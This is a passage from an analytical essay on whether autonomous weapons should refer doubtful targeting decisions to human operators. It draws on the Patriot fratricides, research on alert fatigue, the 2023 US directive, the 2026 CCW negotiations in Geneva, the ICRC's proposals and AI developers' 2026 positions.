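During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft that the system had misclassified as missiles. On 23 March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

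According to the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss, the crew that shot it down saw a symbol on their screen indicating a radar-homing missile flying straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer, and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

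The Patriot had not flagged its classification as doubtful, so this was not a failure of referral as its designers imagine it. But the crew were in much the same position as an operator who receives a badly described request. Most of their information had come through the machine, they had very little time, and waiting seemed likely to get them killed. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement and control. Having a human in the decision had not been enough, because his training and the short time available gave him little reason to disagree with the machine.

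### Too many requests

Needless referrals take up the operator's time and may make him worse at handling the requests that matter. Of the 135 referrals in the example, the machine would have been right in 119. An operator who approved every suggestion without looking would be right 88% of the time, and he might see no sign for days that he had stopped paying attention.

Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of those decisions were correct, because the warning didn't matter for that patient. But a doctor who has rightly dismissed fifty warnings may dismiss the next one too quickly.

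People also miss things more often when those things are rare. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool, much as airport staff search baggage for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If a weapon referred all 1,000 encounters to its operator, only 20 of them, or 2%, would be cases the machine would have got wrong, compared with about 12% of the 135 referrals. The operator would receive every hard case but might overlook many more of them.

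The rule for when to ask assumed a fixed penalty for each referral and a fixed error rate for the human. If needless referrals raise that error rate, each one makes the answers to other requests less reliable, so the best threshold for asking is higher than the rule gives. Designers could find that threshold only by testing the weapon and its operators together, over shifts of realistic length.

Airports insert pictures of fake weapons into the baggage images that their staff examine. An army could do the same by mixing requests whose right answers it already knows in with the real ones. This would give the operator more mistakes to find and let his superiors measure how many he misses. But the tests would add to the queue, so the army would have to stop them at busy moments, when his attention is most likely to fail.

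### Whether the human judges any better

Even when a weapon correctly recognises a hard case and refers it to an attentive operator with a good view of the scene, the operator may find it just as hard and judge badly. Sparrow accepts that Arkin "has argued persuasively" that soldiers are quite bad at behaving ethically in war. In the survey Arkin cites, more than a quarter of soldiers and Marines had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond.

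The soldiers and Marines in that survey were serving in a war zone, where many of them had reason to be afraid or angry. An operator at a distant base isn't in danger from the man by the road, so he can wait, just as Arkin says a robot can, and he is less likely to see every movement as a threat. At a distance, though, he may come to see people as marks on a screen, and long periods with little to do make people perform worse. But an army can choose who answers, so a request could go to an experienced officer with a lawyer beside him, which is seldom possible for a platoon under fire.

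For referral to work, the human only has to do better than the machine in the cases it refers, even if he is not a good judge in general. If the two err equally often in those cases, asking him takes time and saves no lives, although it leaves a person who can answer for the decision. Arkin's evidence weakens any argument that assumes human judgement is sound, but it doesn't show that the machine would do better in the cases it has marked as doubtful.

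### The American directive

The 2023 directive comes close to making referral a legal requirement for American forces. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within limits on time, area and other conditions that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

Part of this rule requires very little self-assessment. A weapon can use a clock and a navigation system to detect that it has run out of time or left its area, as the naval group's vehicle does at the edge of a marine preserve. The rule is harder to meet where the commander's intentions go beyond such limits. The commander surely intends the weapon to spare a wounded man, but if the software classifies that man as an ambusher, the weapon attacks him on time and in the right area, and nothing prompts it to stop. For that part of the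 rule, the Pentagon depends on the ability that Sparrow doubts a machine can have.

Other parts of the directive rely on people. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". A commander may exercise that judgement before launch, by choosing the type of target and the area, because the directive doesn't require it at the moment of each attack.

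The rule may change, because the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update. The government had not published one by late September, according to a Washington Post article relayed by the Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts drafted "elements" of a possible agreement from 2024 to 2026 and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

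The report characterises such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system" (quoted by Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). A weapon that refers hard cases to a human would still fit this description, because it can attack by itself in the easy ones. Sari points out that the wording could also cover sensors and software that only feed information into an attack. If so, governments might have to review the software that writes the request as well as the weapon itself.

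Shortly before the adoption, the chair recorded the group's understanding that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation, according to a United Nations transcript. If they name only a class of target and the weapon finds the members, the weapon counts as autonomous. The American directive makes almost the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

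Governments found human control much harder to agree on. In December 2025, the experts' draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (CCW GGE on LAWS, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, 2025). At the March 2026 session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, 2026). Some delegations objected that the term "human control" does not appear in the existing laws of war. Pakistan replied that governments should ask whether the safeguards meet the challenges of this century, whatever words the older law uses.

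By August, paragraph 36 of the draft required human judgement and control and set out specific measures, including letting only a human change the targets and keeping the ability to deactivate the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep that paragraph. Another paragraph required the weapon to identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way.

Much of this changed at the end. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) says the two countries revised the text intensively in the final 15 hours and deleted the phrase "predictable and reliable". 谭 adds that they removed a requirement to take ethical considerations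 into account, and that each brought about ten lawyers, too many for smaller delegations to keep up with. Austria later complained publicly that a few delegations had made important deletions at the last minute.

The deleted requirement for human review would have avoided Sparrow's objection about noticing hard cases, but it would also have caused a great many needless referrals. Without the requirement, an army is free to use a weapon that refers decisions to a human only when it detects doubt, or one that never refers them.

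The adopted text still requires human judgement in some form. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law, with details of how people exercise it. He also listed measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. The August draft had used the phrase "human judgement and control". With the new word order, a government could read "human" as describing only the judgement, which would allow software to do some of the controlling.

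Some governments have already adopted narrow readings. Turkey stated for the record that the text does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also reads one measure in paragraph 36 as allowing autonomous functions within limits a human has authorised beforehand. Russia holds that each country should choose its own forms of human control. Under either reading, an army could comply with the text by planning carefully before launch, without referring any decisions to a human during the mission.

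A requirement that people understand a weapon's likely effects does not depend on the machine noticing its own limits, because testers and commanders have to find those limits by measuring where the weapon fails. Sparrow himself relies on this kind of outside assessment when he accepts autonomous weapons at sea. The assessment is only as good as the tests, and a requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable would have given governments a firmer basis for demanding good tests.

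The treaty's parties considered the report at a week-long conference that ended on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating binding rules. The conference instead gave the experts two more years to draft an agreement and postponed the choice between binding and voluntary rules, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons yet requires them to consult a human. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called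 the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC wants binding rules that would keep autonomous weapons away from many hard cases. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) supported the draft's requirements for human judgement, predictability and reliability, but asked for two additions. One would ban weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profiles represent people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

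The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on people who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The proposed ban on such weapons would protect the motionless soldier from direct attack without requiring the weapon to recognise that he is wounded or that his case is hard to judge.

The restriction on objects deals with a different problem, which is that a target's status can change after launch. An army may use a civilian bus to carry troops in the morning and return it to civilian use by the afternoon. A weapon that the enemy launched against the bus that morning might not detect the change, whereas a tank seldom becomes a civilian object between launch and attack. Under this rule, nobody could lawfully have sent an autonomous weapon to find propane tanks at a petrol station.

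Some hard cases would remain, such as a taxi parked beside a military convoy, or a badly damaged warship whose crew can no longer fight but which is still a warship by nature. For these, the ICRC relies on its other requirements, especially human judgement and limits on the weapon's effects. Its proposal would disadvantage armies that want autonomous weapons for fighting infantry, the use that Sparrow also thinks is least likely to be lawful.

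### What AI developers said in 2026

Developers of advanced AI models have had to take positions too. In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to loosen its terms of use, which prohibit using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight and for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that even the most advanced AI models were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and that the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers did not yet exist. When the company refused to change its terms, the government designated it a "supply chain risk", although the military went on using Claude in its war on Iran, as Varella reports.

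Amodei's statement matters because he has access to his company's internal tests and a commercial reason to say the opposite. He was judging reliability in general, in a year when models improved quickly, and his statement doesn't settle whether a model could recognise when to ask for help. He was also talking about general-purpose models, while many weapons use narrower software, such as the Harpy's library of radar signals. But if a company doubts both its model and the available oversight, an army has little reason to expect that referring decisions to a human will make up for the model's mistakes.

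Hours after Anthropic's designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to the contract wording that Varella quotes, OpenAI's system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". This condition depends on what the rules require, not on the machine's doubts about itself. The Pentagon's 2023 directive calls for appropriate human judgement, and American diplomats in Geneva have refused to accept the term "human control". Unless some other law or policy explicitly requires human control, the government could argue that the clause seldom applies.
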